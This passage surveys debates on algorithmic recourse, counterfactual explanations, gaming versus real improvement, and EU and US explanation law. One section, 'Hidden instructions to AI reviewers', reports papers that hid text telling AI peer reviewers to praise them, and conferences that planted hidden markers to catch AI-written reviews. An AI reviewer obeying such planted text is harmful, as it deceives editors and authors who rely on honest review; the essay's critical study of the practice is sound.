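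Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan (2020), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that this kind of advice makes several assumptions. One is that a change in an input corresponds to a clear action. The woman might try to raise her income by changing jobs, and the lender might then refuse her because she has only just started the new one. Another is that a decision can be separated from the rest of a person's life. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe an academic who fails to find a job and asks for advice. Research universities tell him to publish more, while small teaching colleges tell him to stop publishing and teach.

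Barocas and colleagues also question the assumption that the model will stay the same while people act, since the lender may retrain it. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano would put an expiry date on the advice and make the lender honour it until then. Ustun and colleagues warn that even if the model stays the same, a person may do everything on a shortened list and still be refused because she has changed another input that the list didn't mention.

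Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, object to advice even when it works. In their example, a fire spreads quickly through a block of flats because the developer used illegal materials. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had owned no books or furniture and had installed fountains along the walls. The tenants could follow this advice next time, but it hides the developer's fault. Similarly, a bank whose model refuses a 65-year-old mainly because of his age could tell him that he would have got the loan with $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income. That might be true, but it would lead him to focus on his debts when he might have grounds for a complaint.

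A complicated model may have thousands of possible counterfactuals for a single decision. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh compare the choice among them to p-hacking, in which researchers try one analysis after another until they get a publishable result. A bank could pick the explanations that make it look fair. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh want developers to register their method for choosing explanations in advance, and to always give people the main reasons for a decision, with advice as an optional extra. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022), in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, propose that such advice no longer be called an explanation.

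This objection is strong against lenders that offer advice instead of reasons. It is weaker against Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, whose notice also tells people how to challenge the record. But a person can only challenge an unfair rule if she knows what it is. Reasons alone would not be enough either, since the woman with the card debt would still not know how much she has to pay off.

### What the law requires

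In the European Union and the United States, the law mostly entitles people to reasons for a decision. Neither has a general rule that entitles refused applicants to a list of steps that would get them accepted.

The main EU law on contesting automated decisions is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that producing a credit score counts as such a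 decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about what this meant, and Wachter and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation. The Court settled much of the argument on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of how the system worked and of the result it reached in their case. The organisation must describe, in a form they can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough.

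The Court added that it could be sufficient to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, and it is the nearest EU law comes to giving people a way to change a decision. But the Court offered it as one acceptable way to explain a decision, so an organisation may use another. An organisation that does use this kind of explanation need not describe changes that the person can make.

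Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy. Under the ruling, a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much she may see. A national law can't exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian provision did. A lender that fears gaming can therefore still ask to withhold some details, but the authority or court now decides.

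Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that a human makes with the help of an AI system, which the GDPR's right often doesn't cover. It applies to most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, hiring and public benefits. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't give them a way to change the decision, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right to an explanation.

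The article's original start date was 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force. The *National Law Review* reported that month that it had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the rest. Article 86 is not one of these duties, but it depends on the same classification, so a refused applicant probably could not make much use of it before December 2027.

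The US rule on refusal notices applies whether or not a computer made the decision, and it too requires only reasons. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, though, a lender that relied on a credit report must also tell the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute any errors in it. So the woman can challenge the report if it wrongly shows a debt of $3,000. If she really does owe $3,000, the lender must give her a reason, but she has to work out for herself how to change the decision.

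## The view that only real improvement counts

Suppose the lender gives the woman with the card debt a list of steps that would get her the loan. People who think that only real improvement counts would include the $2,000 payment but not the two new cards, though either would change the decision. They consider an action legitimate if it changes the target, not just the prediction.

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* argues that guiding people toward real improvement is better for both sides. A lender that advises people to open cards, and promises to accept everyone who does, has made a "binding commitment to misclassification". If it promises nothing, people may open the cards and then find that the model has changed. Neither problem arises when people become better borrowers, because any accurate model should accept them. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala,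 Gupta and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case about lending, and warns that careless advice leads people to open dummy card accounts, which makes the lender's model less accurate.

### Causes, effects and the prediction

A causal graph makes the criterion more precise. In this kind of diagram, an arrow from A to B means that changing A can change B. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives one for a company that screens applicants for a software engineering job. The target is how well qualified the applicant is. An arrow runs from having a master's degree to being qualified, because the degree teaches people software engineering. Another runs from being qualified to being active on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. Arrows also run from the degree and the GitHub activity to the prediction, because the model uses both.

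GitHub activity has no causal effect on the target, qualification, so an applicant who uses a tool that automatically publishes something every day changes her score but not her qualification. Earning the degree changes her qualification, and through it her GitHub activity and her score.

Some features predict the target but neither cause it nor result from it. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) gives the example of an insurer whose model treats owning a minivan as a sign of low risk, because defensive drivers tend to buy them. Defensive driving affects both the choice of car and the insurance risk, but the minivan itself does not affect the risk. A reckless driver who buys one gets a better score but drives as badly as before. The woman's card limit may be like the minivan, if the habit of paying on time leads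 both to higher limits and to repaid loans.

### Why rewarding improvement takes causal knowledge

Miller and colleagues turn the criterion into a measure of a whole decision rule. For a rule f, the improvement it brings about is

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y]

Y is the target and E is the average over everyone. If 70 of 100 applicants would have repaid before responding to the rule and 74 would repay afterwards, I(f) is 0.04. They say a rule encourages improvement if I(f) is above zero and encourages gaming otherwise. Because I(f) is an average, a rule can count as encouraging improvement even if most people game it. If 90 applicants opened cards and 10 paid off debts, I(f) would still be positive.

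The measure depends on what people find easy to change as well as on what causes what. Suppose that training makes programmers more skilled, skilled programmers make more open-source contributions, and an employer's model looks only at contributions. Write a for the extra training a candidate does and b for the extra contributions she makes. Each extra contribution is worth 1 to her, and the effort costs her

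½(2a² − 2ab + b²)

The middle term means that training makes contributing easier. Adding two contributions costs her 2 without training, but only 1 in total if she also adds one unit of training. Her best response is to add both, which raises her skill by one unit. Without the middle term she would add contributions but not train, so the same model would reward only gaming.

Miller and colleagues then prove that nobody can reliably design rules that reward improvement without working out what causes what. If a procedure could take past records and the cost of each change, and either produce a rule that rewards improvement or report that none exists, anyone who had it could use it to discover causes. For example, when the records show only that contributions and skill go together, they could use it to find out which leads to which.

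1. Treat skill as the target.
2. Set the costs so that people can change their contributions for free, while changing anything else costs more than any reward.
3. Ask the procedure for a rule that rewards improvement.

If contributing builds skill, some change in contributions would make people more skilled. A rule could reward exactly that change, so the procedure has to produce a rule. If contributions only result from skill, changing them can't improve skill, and the procedure has to report that no rule exists. The result therefore shows whether contributing causes skill or skill causes contributions. Repeating this test for every linked pair of features gives the direction of every arrow in the causal graph. Past records alone generally can't establish these directions, although experiments can.

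The proof assumes that changing a cause can always raise the average of what it affects. That assumption can be false, for example when a cause makes outcomes more varied but no better on average.

The result is about a procedure that works in every case, so a lender could still get one rule right by luck, or because it already knows that people with less debt find it easier to pay. Miller and colleagues say they have shown that designers need causal research, not that there is any new barrier to doing it. Intuition is a poor substitute for that research. Employers might expect rewarding punctuality to raise productivity, for example, but the evidence the paper cites suggests otherwise.

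Some earlier research avoided the problem by assuming that changes take effort only if they raise the target, and take more effort the more they raise it. Miller and colleagues show that this assumption implicitly requires the same causal knowledge. If the target depends linearly on its causes, knowing how much effort it takes to raise or lower each feature is enough to identify which features are causes.

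### Advice that aims at the target

A lender that knows the causes could redesign its model so that gaming no longer pays, but it might have to give up some accuracy, because features that are easy to game can be very good predictors. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* proposes to change the advice and leave those features in the model. Its formula is almost the same as that of causal recourse:

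Causal recourse: minimise cost(A; x), subject to P(Ŷ = 1 | x, do(A)) ≥ q

Improvement-focused: minimise cost(A; x), subject to P(Y = 1 | x, do(A)) ≥ q

As before, x is the list of facts about the person and A is an action. The term do(A) means she takes the action, and q is a required probability, such as 0.95. Ŷ = 1 means the model accepts her, and Y = 1 means she really is a good risk. Causal recourse selects the easiest action that will probably get her accepted, while the improvement-focused version selects the easiest one that will probably make her a good risk. The second formula can therefore recommend only changes to causes of Y.

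To calculate the probability in the second formula, the lender adds an equation for the target to its causal model and follows the same three steps as in the income example. It doesn't know whether she would repay as things stand, so it considers both possibilities and weights each by its probability. If it knows only the arrows in the model and not the equations, it can instead use the average effect on similar people, which is less accurate for any one person.

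The paper's main example is a hospital that uses a model to decide which visitors without a recent Covid test may enter. The target is being free of Covid. In the simplest version, the model uses only whether visitors are vaccinated and whether they have symptoms. In the paper's invented data, half of the visitors are vaccinated, and 91% of the vaccinated are free of Covid, compared with 9% of the unvaccinated. Symptoms correctly indicate whether someone is infected 95% of the time. A model fitted to such data admits everyone without symptoms, vaccinated or not.

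Out of 1,000 visitors, about 500 would have symptoms, of whom about 475 would have Covid. Suppressing symptoms, for instance with cough drops, is assumed to be five times easier than getting vaccinated, so causal recourse recommends it. If all 500 follow the advice, the hospital admits the 475 infected people among them, and the model's accuracy on these visitors falls from 95% to 5%.

The improvement-focused formula recommends vaccination and ignores symptoms, because changing symptoms does not affect the infection. The example is crude, since it assumes vaccination works at once, even on people who are already ill. It also shows that the criterion can leave some people without recourse, such as a vaccinated visitor with symptoms, who has no cause left to change.

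A person who has improved still needs the model to notice. The paper proves that she will be accepted with a probability of at least

(q − t) / (1 − t)

where t is the score the model requires. If q is 0.95 and t is 0.5, the probability is at least 0.9. In the worst case, everyone who is accepted scores 1 and everyone who is refused scores just 0.5. For the average score to be 0.95, nine people in ten must then be accepted.

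This works only if the model's scores are still right on average for people who have taken the action. The paper shows that this holds when people change only causes of the target and no unmeasured factor influences both the features and the target. Changing symptoms breaks the link between symptoms and infection that the model relies on.

### How the methods compare in simulations

The paper tested the methods on simulated people, because nobody can observe what would have happened to a real person who had acted differently. In the first of four settings, every input was a cause of the target, and in the second, one input was an effect of the target. The third imitated an employer that predicts programming skill from education, experience and GitHub statistics, and the fourth was a more detailed Covid screen. Each setting had ten runs with 200 people. The table gives the results when both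 methods had the full equations and q was 0.95, with causal recourse first in each column.

| Setting | Truly qualified afterwards | Accepted by a similar model | Average effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs are causes | 49% / 95% | 67% / 99% | 2.44 / 4.08 |
| One input is an effect | 23% / 96% | 73% / 98% | 2.18 / 3.32 |
| Programming skill | 0% / 98% | 66% / 98% | 0.11 / 11.23 |
| Covid screen | 0% / 95% | 99% / 95% | 0.54 / 1.97 |

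The original model accepted everyone who followed causal recourse and at least 95% of those who followed the improvement-focused advice. In the programming setting, applicants who followed causal recourse only improved their GitHub profiles, so the employer would have had to accept people who were no better at the job. Even where all the inputs were causes of qualification, only about half of those who followed causal recourse became qualified. The advice moved them just far enough for the model to accept them, which is the problem Fokkema and colleagues describe.

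The "similar model" was another model trained on the same data, with about the same accuracy. The paper concludes that gaming advice is fragile because such models often reject the people who follow it. That holds in three of the settings, but in the Covid screen the similar models accepted 99% of the people who followed the advice. Models trained on the same old data still rely on symptoms, and correcting this takes data from people who have suppressed theirs.

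Real improvement also took much more effort, about a hundred times as much in the programming setting. That figure depends on the effort values the paper chose, which were 5 for each step up in education or experience and 0.0001 for each extra contribution. The gap is still a problem for the view, because the people who most need a loan or a job are often the least able to make the effort.

In the simulations, the method used the same equations that had generated the data. The paper acknowledges that such equations are rarely available in practice. The results show that the method works when the lender knows the causes, but not how much worse its advice becomes when the lender is wrong about them.

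Changing the advice doesn't stop gaming either. The hospital's model still admits anyone without symptoms, and a visitor who works that out can take cough drops whatever the notice recommends. The earlier paper on minivans accepts that some people will want a full explanation of the model, for example to check that it is fair, and would give it to them on request. But it proposes that the lender guarantee acceptance only for real improvement. The woman could then find out that new cards would raise her score, though the lender wouldn't promise that they would still do so when she reapplied.

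### True information the lender had not seen

Suppose the woman has paid her rent on time for six years, but her credit report doesn't show it. She has the payments added, and her score goes up. She is no more likely to repay than before, so by the strict criterion she has gamed the score. The same would be true if she got the credit bureau to remove a debt that was never hers. Hardly anyone would object to either, which suggests that the criterion is incomplete.

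Reporting rent is becoming easier. In November 2026, ClearScore began to let private tenants in the UK add rent payments to their records at all three main credit bureaus for free (Loc, 2026, *ClearScore launches free rent reporting to credit bureaus*). In the United States, only about 13% of renters have on-time payments on their reports, according to VantageScore, a credit-scoring company. The Urban Institute, a US research organisation, ran a randomised trial that compared renters who reported their payments with renters who had not yet started to (GlobeSt, 2025, *Rent reporting emerges as a must have amenity for credit conscious renters*). NLIHC's *Memo to Members*, a newsletter from a US housing group, presents the findings as promising for tenants who started with a low credit score or none.

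The new information also seems to make scores more accurate. National Mortgage News' *Rental data may improve credit model predictability by 10% or more* describes a study in which the credit bureau TransUnion examined 1 million people whose rent payments were on file at the end of 2018. Including the payments made credit models at least 10% better at predicting who would fall seriously behind on debts in 2019. In a study of more than half a million renters, VantageScore found that their on-time payments helped its score identify 11% more defaults. Both companies sell credit data or scores, so they have an interest in the result.

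People who hold the improvement view can reply that disclosure is a separate category, because it changes what the lender knows about a person without changing the person. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* allows for this by separating recourse from contesting a decision, and notes that a successful challenge may be another way to reverse the decision. The criterion would then permit any action that raises the target or gives the lender true and relevant information about it.

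Requiring that the score become more accurate isn't enough. Suppose the model underrates the woman, and opening two cards happens to raise her score to where it should be. An unreliable borrower could have raised his score the same way. The rent record is different because only people who have paid their rent can show one.

Most US efforts to promote rent reporting add only on-time payments, according to the Kansas City Fed. A tenant who paid late four times in a year might show eight good payments and no bad ones. Each entry would be true, but together they would make him look more reliable than he is. VantageScore's result suggests that even these one-sided records are informative on the whole, though that could change as more people use them. Lenders may also start to see a missing rent record as a bad sign, which would hurt tenants who paid on time but never heard of rent reporting.

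Disclosure can also lead to improvement. A tenant who knows that her rent payments count has a new reason to pay on time. The trial measured whether tenants paid rent on time, according to its project page, NEFE's *New Pathways for Credit Building*.

### Actions that do some of each

Many actions raise both the score and the target, but not equally. Suppose a short coding course raises an applicant's chance of doing well in a job from 40% to 45%, while the employer's model raises its estimate from 40% to 70%. The course has improved her a little and made her look much better than she is. By Miller and colleagues' measure this is improvement, because the target has gone up. The improvement-focused formula also requires her chance of doing well to be high enough, so it would not recommend the course by itself if q were 0.95.

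One reply is to treat improvement as a matter of degree. Avasarala and colleagues' model has separate terms for how much an action changes a person's features and how much it changes the target, so one action can change both to different degrees. In the example, 5 points of the applicant's 30-point gain are earned and 25 are not. The employer can then measure how much of a gain is earned, but the applicant no longer gets a simple answer about whether she may take the course.

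The same change in a feature can also come from different actions. If the woman's savings rise by $1,000, she may have cut her spending, or her brother may have lent her the money for a week. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) argues that it can be meaningless to call a visible feature causal or non-causal, because the reasons for a change in it may be hidden. This objection doesn't defeat the criterion, which concerns what people do. But the lender sees only the savings, and the improvement-focused formula describes an action as setting a feature to a new value, so it treats a spending cut and a loan the same unless the lender also collects information on where the money came from.

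Some goods are limited, so improvement may not be enough. If a university has 100 places and every rejected applicant becomes better qualified, the applicants will have met the criterion and will know more, but the university will still reject the same number of people. The minivan paper acknowledges that the threshold may then rise and the university may not honour its advice.

### When the target itself is disputed

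All of this assumes that everyone agrees on the target. Repaying a loan is a fairly clear target, but even then the lender may have a different one. If a card company makes most of its money from interest and cares mainly about profit, a customer who pays off her debt becomes less valuable to it. Paying off the debt, which counts as improvement when the target is repayment, would then count against her.

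The target is much less clear in hiring. An employer might train its model on managers' ratings of past employees and treat a high rating as the mark of a good hire. If managers tended to favour people who stayed late, a test based on those ratings would count an applicant as improved when she learned to stay late, even if she did no more work. It would miss an applicant who became better at the job in ways that managers didn't notice. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* lists vague targets, such as those in hiring, among the unsolved problems that affect its method and every other kind of recourse.

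Defenders of the view can reply that this is a reason to choose a better target, such as the quality of the person's work, not to accept gaming. They can add that every method that uses the same ratings has the same fault, even one that ignores causes. They are right, but someone, usually the employer, has to decide what the better target is. Miller and colleagues note that people tend to use "gaming" and "improvement" as moral judgements, usually from the point of view of whoever runs the system.

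*Strategic Evaluation* (2023) argues that evaluators also act in their own interest, and that whether people are right to respond strategically often depends on whether the evaluation is defensible. If a rule is bad, it may not be wrong to game it, or worthwhile to improve by its standard. The improvement-focused paper concedes in a footnote that gaming "may be justified when predictors perform morally questionable tasks".

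## The view that gaming is sometimes justified

People who think that gaming is sometimes justified want to know what the decision-maker has done before they blame the applicant.

In their law review article *The Algorithm Game*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) give the example of a man who buys carrots he never eats and straps his step counter to his dog so that an algorithm will rate him as healthy. They call this gaming but use the word without disapproval, because they think gamers' motives range from "parasitic, to benign, to downright noble". They also expect people to call gaming cheating when poor people do it and shrewd when rich people do.

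People cannot always tell in advance what a system's operator will count as gaming. *Rethinking Gaming* (Kozlowska, 2021) summarises Ziewitz's fieldwork on UK consultants who help websites appear higher in search results. The consultants had to keep to "good" optimisation and avoid "bad", but the boundary kept shifting, and the search engine's operators left them to sort out much of the moral uncertainty.

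Slee (2019), in *The incompatible incentives of private sector AI*, finds Google's attitude to gaming inconsistent. Google keeps its search algorithms secret partly to stop websites from gaming them, but when critics accused it of dodging tax by moving $23 billion to Bermuda, it replied that it complied with the tax laws everywhere it operated. Slee classifies responses to an algorithm by whether the information given is true and whether the response serves the algorithm's purpose, and thinks that every combination can be ethical. For example, if an employer interviews only people with degrees, an applicant who gets an easy degree just to pass the filter gives true information but defeats the filter's purpose, while one who invents a degree but would be excellent at the job gives false information that serves that purpose.

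### Moves, countermoves and four values

Bambauer and Zarsky sort gaming into four moves:

- *Avoidance* means staying out of the system's sight. On New Year's Eve, even sober drivers take longer routes to miss police checkpoints.
- *Altered conduct* means behaving differently so that a true record looks better, as the woman with the card debt would by opening two new cards.
- *Altered input* means giving the system false information, such as an invented income.
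- *Obfuscation* means flooding the system with misleading data, often in protest. In 2016 more than a million Facebook users said they were at Standing Rock, the site of a protest against an oil pipeline, after a rumour that police were using such posts to identify protesters.

Designers respond to gaming by hiding the rule, changing it often, making it more complicated or collecting more data. They can also rely on things that people find hard to change, such as where they live. Bambauer and Zarsky judge both gaming and the responses to it by their effects on accuracy, distributional fairness, efficiency and autonomy.

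Gaming usually makes a score less accurate, with rare exceptions, such as a job applicant whose clever use of a loophole reveals a talent the score had missed. But lenders have to decide somehow, so it is more useful to compare a gamed score with whatever would replace it than with a perfect score.

Gaming takes time, money and information, so the people who gain from it tend to be richer and better educated. People whose conscience stops them from gaming lose out. Occasionally gaming benefits less well-off people instead. Some scholars think that US tax law leaves tips and small businesses' income easy to under-report in order to help the people who earn them. Measures against gaming also harm some people. A lender that switches from card balances to postcodes may prevent gaming, but it will penalise people for living in poor neighbourhoods.

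Gaming is inefficient even when moves and countermoves cancel out, because both sides have wasted effort. Autonomy is the only one of these values that clearly favours gaming. Gaming gives people some control over how others judge them and lets them protest against a system without waiting for a court or legislature to act.

Bambauer and Zarsky don't rank the four values. They want lawmakers to say openly which values they are putting first, since existing laws make the choice implicitly. Some US states, for example, forbid employers to ask applicants about criminal convictions. People can't change their convictions, so these laws help rehabilitated offenders, but they also push employers towards information that is easier to game.

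The article assumes that the algorithm uses only legal and ethical inputs, so it leaves out the rules that people have most reason to game, such as one that discriminates by race. When the rule has no fault, autonomy is a weak defence of gaming because it applies to everyone who games. A drug courier who clears fast-food wrappers out of his car because he knows police treat them as suspicious is also exercising autonomy. Bambauer and Zarsky expect other interests to outweigh autonomy in most such cases.

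### When preventing gaming harms good applicants

A lender's defence against gaming can itself be the fault in the rule. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* measures the harm as the social burden, the average cost that qualified people would have to bear to get accepted:

B(f) = E[ min c(x, x′) over all x′ with f(x′) = 1 | y = 1 ]

Here f is the lender's rule, x is what the lender would see if the person changed nothing, and x′ is any alternative that the rule accepts. The cost of moving from x to x′ is c(x, x′), and y = 1 restricts the average to people who would repay. The measure counts this cost even for people who would find it too high and give up.

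In the earlier example, with one applicant at each score from 500 to 699 and good borrowers from 600 up, the lender has these choices if each point costs 1:

| Bar | Bad borrowers who get loans | Average cost to a good borrower |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 40 | 0 |
| 620 | 20 | 2.1 |
| 640 | 0 | 8.2 |

The paper proves that this trade-off is general, provided that looking like a better risk always takes more effort and looking like a worse one takes none. If nobody gamed, the most accurate lender would accept everyone who was more likely to repay than not. Once people do game, a lender can be more accurate than that rule only by raising its threshold, which never makes it easier for anyone to qualify. So every gain in accuracy adds to the burden on good borrowers. Earlier methods either ignored gaming or chose the threshold that made the fewest mistakes, which also puts the heaviest burden on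 good borrowers of any sensible threshold. In most cases, the paper recommends a threshold between these two. An aid organisation, for example, can't let false claims use up its supplies after a disaster, but it also shouldn't make victims go to great expense to qualify.

This supports a limited defence of gaming. With the bar at 640, a good borrower who starts at 610 has to add 30 points to get a loan that she would have got with her existing score if the bar were 600. The lender raised the bar because it expected applicants to add points, and it makes the right decision about her only if she does, so it has little ground to object when she opens a credit card to raise her score.

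### When gaming costs some people more

The bar of 640 works only if everyone can add points equally easily. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, study two groups that differ in how easily they can game a system. They have in mind differences like access to coaching for the SAT, a US university admissions test. That access tends to vary with income and race.

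Suppose acceptance is worth 40. Members of one group pay 1 for each point they add to their score, so they can add up to 40 points. Members of the other group pay 2, so they can add only 20. A good borrower from the second group who starts at 610 would have to pay 60 to reach the cutoff of 640, so she is rejected, as is everyone in her group who starts between 600 and 619.

The lender could lower the bar to 620, which would be exactly right for her group. But then members of the other group who start between 580 and 599 would get loans that they probably won't repay. At 630 it would make both mistakes, each over half the range of scores. It could avoid both only by setting a different bar for each group, which the law seldom allows when the groups differ by something like race. Hu and colleagues prove that every bar worth choosing has this pattern. Any bad risks the lender accepts come from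 the group that can game more easily, and any good risks it refuses come from the other group.

Helping the second group to game can leave applicants worse off. Suppose the lender starts with a bar of 620 and then pays half of that group's costs. Everyone can now add 40 points, so the lender raises the bar to 640 and makes no mistakes. The woman at 610 used to pay 20 for 10 points, and now she pays 30 for 30 points. Nobody in either group gains, and everyone who starts between 601 and 639 has to pay more. Hu and colleagues call such results paradoxical because the subsidy benefits only the lender.

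Subsidies work better when they don't pay for gaming. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) models a lender that advises applicants on how to qualify and helps them pay to follow the advice, but not to manipulate the system. As the help increases, each group's cost falls towards zero, and so does the difference in cost between groups.

Groups can bear unequal burdens even if gaming is equally hard for them. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* uses 301,536 US credit scores to show that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. A larger share of them therefore start below any given bar, and raising the bar adds more to their burden. The calculation assumes that every point is equally hard to gain, and it doesn't use data on people trying to raise their scores. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case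 Social Burden* (2025) points out that passing a common fairness test, which requires accepting the same share of qualified people from each group, does not guarantee similar burdens.

These results are a good reason to criticise the rule but a poor general defence of gaming, because gaming is least useful to the people the rule harms most. The lender set the bar at 640 because other applicants could game their scores, and the woman at 610 can't game hers enough to reach it.

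### Tools that let people push back

People who can't game a system effectively alone may do better together. In *POTs* (2018), Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues propose *protective optimisation technologies*, tools that let people reduce the harm a system does to them without the cooperation of whoever runs it. *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (2018) describes simpler methods that people were already using. Residents reported false road closures to Waze, a navigation app, to keep its users off their streets, and Uber drivers switched off their apps at the same time to push up fares.

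Kulynych and colleagues designed a tool to counter a bank's model that wrongly refuses people with little money in their accounts. The tool identifies which of the loans the bank is willing to give would help most. Volunteers who resemble the refused people on paper then take out these loans and repay them. When the bank retrains its model on the new records, the model rates the wrongly refused people as better risks. In a simulation with 1,000 German loan records, adding ten such loans to the bank's 800 training records prevented nine wrongful refusals, or seven when other people also took out loans in the meantime.

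Every added loan is real and the volunteers repay it, so nobody lies to the bank. But in the simulation the bank also approved more people who would default, and their number rose sharply once the volunteers had added seven loans. Kulynych and colleagues admit that the tactic moves the harm to the bank, and that easier credit can hurt poor borrowers in the long run. The simulation also assumed that the volunteers had the bank's training data, though the paper argues that similar data might be enough.

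Their other tool helps a town keep Waze traffic out by slowing some of its own streets, for instance with lower speed limits or speed bumps. In their calculations for Leonia, New Jersey, the app starts sending drivers through the town when highway traffic slows to about 31 mph. If the town could make its streets take up to 75% longer to drive, the app would not do this until highway traffic slowed to 19 mph. Residents' own trips would also take longer, and the traffic would probably go through another town.

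Kulynych and colleagues expect companies to call such tools gaming. They answer that the tools are for the people least able to deal with a system's consequences, and that using them can expose the system's injustices. They concede that if several groups use tools against each other, those with the most knowledge and money will probably win.

### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Some researchers who review papers for journals and conferences now have an AI system write the review. Price (2025), in *Hidden AI Prompts in Academic Papers Spark Concern About Research Integrity*, relays a mid-2025 report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, which found 17 papers with hidden text, from 14 universities in eight countries. Human readers would not notice the text, but it instructed any AI system that read the file to review the paper favourably. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit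 AI-Assisted Peer Review*, counts 18 papers and treats the practice as research misconduct.

Some authors defended hiding messages in their papers. Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* quotes a Waseda University professor, a co-author of one of the papers, who called the text a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI. The complaint had some basis, as the article also describes a scientist who received a review that still contained a chatbot's offer of an improved version. Publishers' rules also differed. According to heise online's *Give only positive reviews*, Springer Nature allows AI in parts of the review process, while Elsevier prohibits it.

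Other authors disagreed, including one who called the text inappropriate and said he would withdraw his paper. The organisers of ICML, a leading machine learning conference, called adding such text misconduct in a 2025 statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces. They had barred reviewers from writing reviews with AI, but did not accept this as an excuse. They compared the practice to bribery, where an author who offers a bribe is guilty even though the reviewer is not supposed to take one.

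At least one author had reason to feel that the rules were unclear. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, describes a conference that rejected a paper for hidden text, although the conference's policies did not explicitly ban it. The author learned only from the rejection that the hidden text was a problem.

The ICML statement allowed hidden text for one purpose, detecting reviewers who used AI. The next year's organisers, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that they hid instructions in the submitted papers that would make an AI system subtly mark any review it wrote. They caught 506 reviewers who had used AI after agreeing not to, and rejected the 497 papers those reviewers had submitted, about 2% of all submissions. When NeurIPS, another large AI conference, hid similar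 text in its papers, some researchers objected that it eroded trust, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*.

The defenders were right that some reviewers break the rules, but that does not explain why their text asked for praise. A hidden marker exposes a careless reviewer whatever the verdict. An instruction to be favourable changes the verdict, and an author who gets a glowing review that way has little reason to report the reviewer.

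Gans (2025), an economist, argues in *Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?* that such manipulation could nonetheless do some good. The paper models reviewers who can read a submission themselves or leave it to an AI system.

1. If AI reviews are cheap, reviewers may leave everything to the AI system. If those reviews are also poor, the whole market collapses.
2. Now suppose that authors can hide instructions and that the chance of getting caught is moderate. Only authors of weak papers take the risk.
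3. Catching hidden text therefore reveals that a paper is probably weak.
4. Reviewers respond by reading some papers themselves, which can keep the market going.

The benefit is likely to be temporary, because it disappears once AI reviews are reasonably accurate, and strong detection is then best. Even while it lasts, it does not excuse authors who hide instructions. In the model, those authors have weak papers, and the benefit comes from catching some of them. The result concerns how strictly conferences should police the practice, not whether an author may do it.

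### Lies and lost places

Critics usually reply to defenders of gaming that it deceives people, which is more convincing for some moves than for others. An applicant who invents an income deceives the lender, but the woman who opens two cards tells no lies. An author's hidden instructions are closer to the invented income, because they work only if the people who rely on the review can't see them.

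Defenders can answer that not everyone is entitled to the truth. The Facebook users who claimed to be at Standing Rock meant to mislead police who they thought were tracking protesters, and anyone who thinks such tracking was wrong may approve. But false information rarely misleads only its target. Residents who report an imaginary road closure also mislead drivers using the app, who did not write its rules.

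The other reply is that gaming can harm rivals. Suppose a university has 100 places, and the applicant it ranks 105th pays for coaching that lifts her to 95th without making her a better student. The person who was 100th is now 101st and loses his place, though he has done nothing wrong and may be the better student. Even if the university deserves to be gamed, he bears the harm. The same happens when a conference accepts a limited number of papers. With loans, one more approval need not mean one fewer for somebody else, so the harm comes later, when the lender raises its bar and rejects the woman at 610.

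The best answer to the objection that gaming harms rivals is that they may already be gaming. If every other applicant has gained 40 points this way, someone who does the same only returns to the rank she would have had if nobody had gamed, and she takes nothing from anyone more deserving. But she can't see how much the others have gamed, and she has a strong incentive to overestimate it. If everyone reasons this way, they all pay for coaching, and those who can afford the most come out ahead.

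### Where defenders and critics could agree

These arguments leave a fairly narrow set of cases that even a critic would find hard to condemn. They meet four conditions:

- The rule wrongs this particular person, because she meets the standard that it is supposed to measure or because it judges her on something that it should not.
- She has no reasonable honest way to put this right, such as an appeal or a chance to show better records.
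- She tells no lies to anyone who is entitled to rely on what she says.
- The cost does not fall on rivals or bystanders.

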